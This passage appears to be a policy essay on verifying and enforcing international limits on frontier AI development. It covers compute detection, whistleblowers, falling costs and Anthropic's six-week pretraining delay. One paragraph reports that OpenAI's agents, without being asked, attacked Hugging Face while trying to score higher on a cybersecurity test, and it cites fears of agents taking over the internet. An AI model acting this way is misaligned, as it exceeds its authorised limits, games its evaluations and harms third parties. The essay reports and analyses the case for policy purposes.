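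People who want a formal limit also disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Four would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

For now, developers mainly follow safety frameworks they write themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such promises partly enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

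The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. None of these rules forbids a company from building a more capable system. A reckless developer might therefore break no norm, which would make it harder to stop than someone the whole field already condemns.

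### What outsiders could detect

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and that about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. So inspectors would have a fairly short list of large sites to check.

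Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, mainly from satellite images. Smaller sites are much harder to find. This estimate comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But even a site several times larger might escape notice if a government tries to hide it.

The supply chain offers another way to find chips. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and one other, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Foreign suppliers' records similarly helped inspectors in Iraq.

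Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are being used for, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that take measurements such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblowing and interviews with staff. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. Some would also require access to the buildings, and Russia's military laboratories never gave that kind of access.

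Research on algorithms, the methods used to build and train models, is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need bigger facilities. Copies of a finished model are also hard to track because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are only a computer file.

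Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If both countries pause but keep adding computing power, a secret restart becomes more dangerous over time. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. Deterring a restart would require more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

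Gan chose the inputs as illustrations, so these dates show how fast detection might have to be but are not forecasts. Of the seven known detection lags in the earlier cases, only those for the iron release off Haida Gwaii and the English balloon were shorter than 6.9 months. Nobody was systematically looking for those violations, so inspectors monitoring an AI agreement should detect violations sooner, but they would have to do so consistently.

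### Colleagues who speak up

AI staff have been far more outspoken than He Jiankui's confidants, who objected to him privately, or Soviet scientists, who risked prison if they talked. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it. *Pacing the Frontier* said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace of AI development.

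Others resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

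California law gives some AI workers more protection than He Jiankui's confidants had. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

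The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go to the press. Both laws largely settle whom to tell within their own territory, but neither requires anyone to report.

The openness of AI staff in 2026 is encouraging, but they were criticising a race that was public and mostly legal. Nobody knows how many would report a colleague, or their own government, for secretly breaking an agreement. Staff on a secret state project might be no freer to speak than the scientists at Biopreparat.

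Scher nevertheless puts whistleblowers first among the measures for finding secret AI projects, and suggests offering them money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Such offers might have helped some Soviet scientists, although few could travel abroad. Baker and colleagues warn that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

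AI research may come to involve fewer people. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of it by the time any international agreement takes effect. A laboratory with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems closely without raising as many legal and moral objections as they would by monitoring people.

Outside observers could partly replace colleagues. An independent observer might have stopped He Jiankui's trial at the first consent meeting. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the company had begun working with them by November. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also stop inviting them, which is a good reason to require them by law, as Amodei proposes.

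### How long cost will remain a barrier

Cost restrains geoengineers because a larger effect requires more material and more aircraft. It may restrain AI developers for a much shorter time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, had fallen 13-fold a year over five years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

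If costs fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. But the decline slows from about 75-fold a year just after models first reach a given level to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

These figures measure the cost of running a model, not of training one. They suggest that once one developer builds a model with dangerous abilities, many others could soon afford to run a model with the same abilities, if they could get one. They do not show that a newcomer could cheaply build a rival to the best systems. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most capable models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot reliably recall the copies.

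Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the computing power needed for a dangerous system may also fall. More people could then break an agreement, and do so at sites that are harder to find.

### What a six-week delay achieved

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

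Lifland estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic had not stopped its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models could continue.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how far such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimated delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

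| Measure | What it would postpone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
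| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but no measure in the table would add close to that much time.

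Although the pretraining delay postpones new capabilities only slightly, its benefit could be large if it gives Anthropic time to prevent the theft of a powerful model. Amodei also believes that one company's good practices spread because rivals compete for the same staff. Still, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than slowdowns that companies decide on as they go. Anthropic's delay applied only to Anthropic, whereas the recombinant DNA pause worked because every leading laboratory observed it.

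Governments face the same problem. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Gan's model partly supports him, since a country that stops alone eventually loses its lead. But it also suggests that the lead would last longer than its size implies, because a follower progresses more slowly when it has less to copy. That might give the leading country some time to negotiate.

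### Whether AI is easier or harder to restrain

There are good reasons to think AI developers pose less danger than the earlier cases suggest. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, regulators know who they are, and most need to sell their products openly. The Next Web reported that in 2026 the White House shut down a model Anthropic had released. By contrast, no American regulator is known to have ordered Make Sunsets to stop launching balloons. A company with large revenues also has much more to lose from a lawsuit than He Jiankui did.

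Liability has limits, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that developers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agrees. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

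Visible products also don't help when the danger arises before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach caused little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might take over the entire internet.

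The attack resembles the Sverdlovsk leak more than He Jiankui's trial, because it was an accident during work that outsiders could not see. It was much harder to conceal than the leak, since the target was another company, and independent evaluators published an investigation in August.

The earlier cases may also understate the danger. Scientists who refrained from cloning people or making mirror bacteria gave up very little. AI developers who held back would give up large revenues, and governments fear losing military and economic power. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Anyone who accepts that argument has a strong reason to break an agreement, or never to join one.

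Harm from AI could also spread much faster. He Jiankui edited a few embryos one at a time, whereas a developer can run many copies of a dangerous model at once. After the earlier violations, people could investigate and change the rules, however slowly. If people permanently lost control of a highly capable AI system, they might never get that chance. Nobody knows how likely this is. Amodei thinks the right choices could make AI's risks very small, but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

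AI is easier to restrain while advanced development still needs huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. This advantage will weaken if costs keep falling and AI systems take over more of the research. An agreement that relies on finding and counting chips would therefore work best if governments adopted it soon, but they have not yet agreed on what it should forbid.
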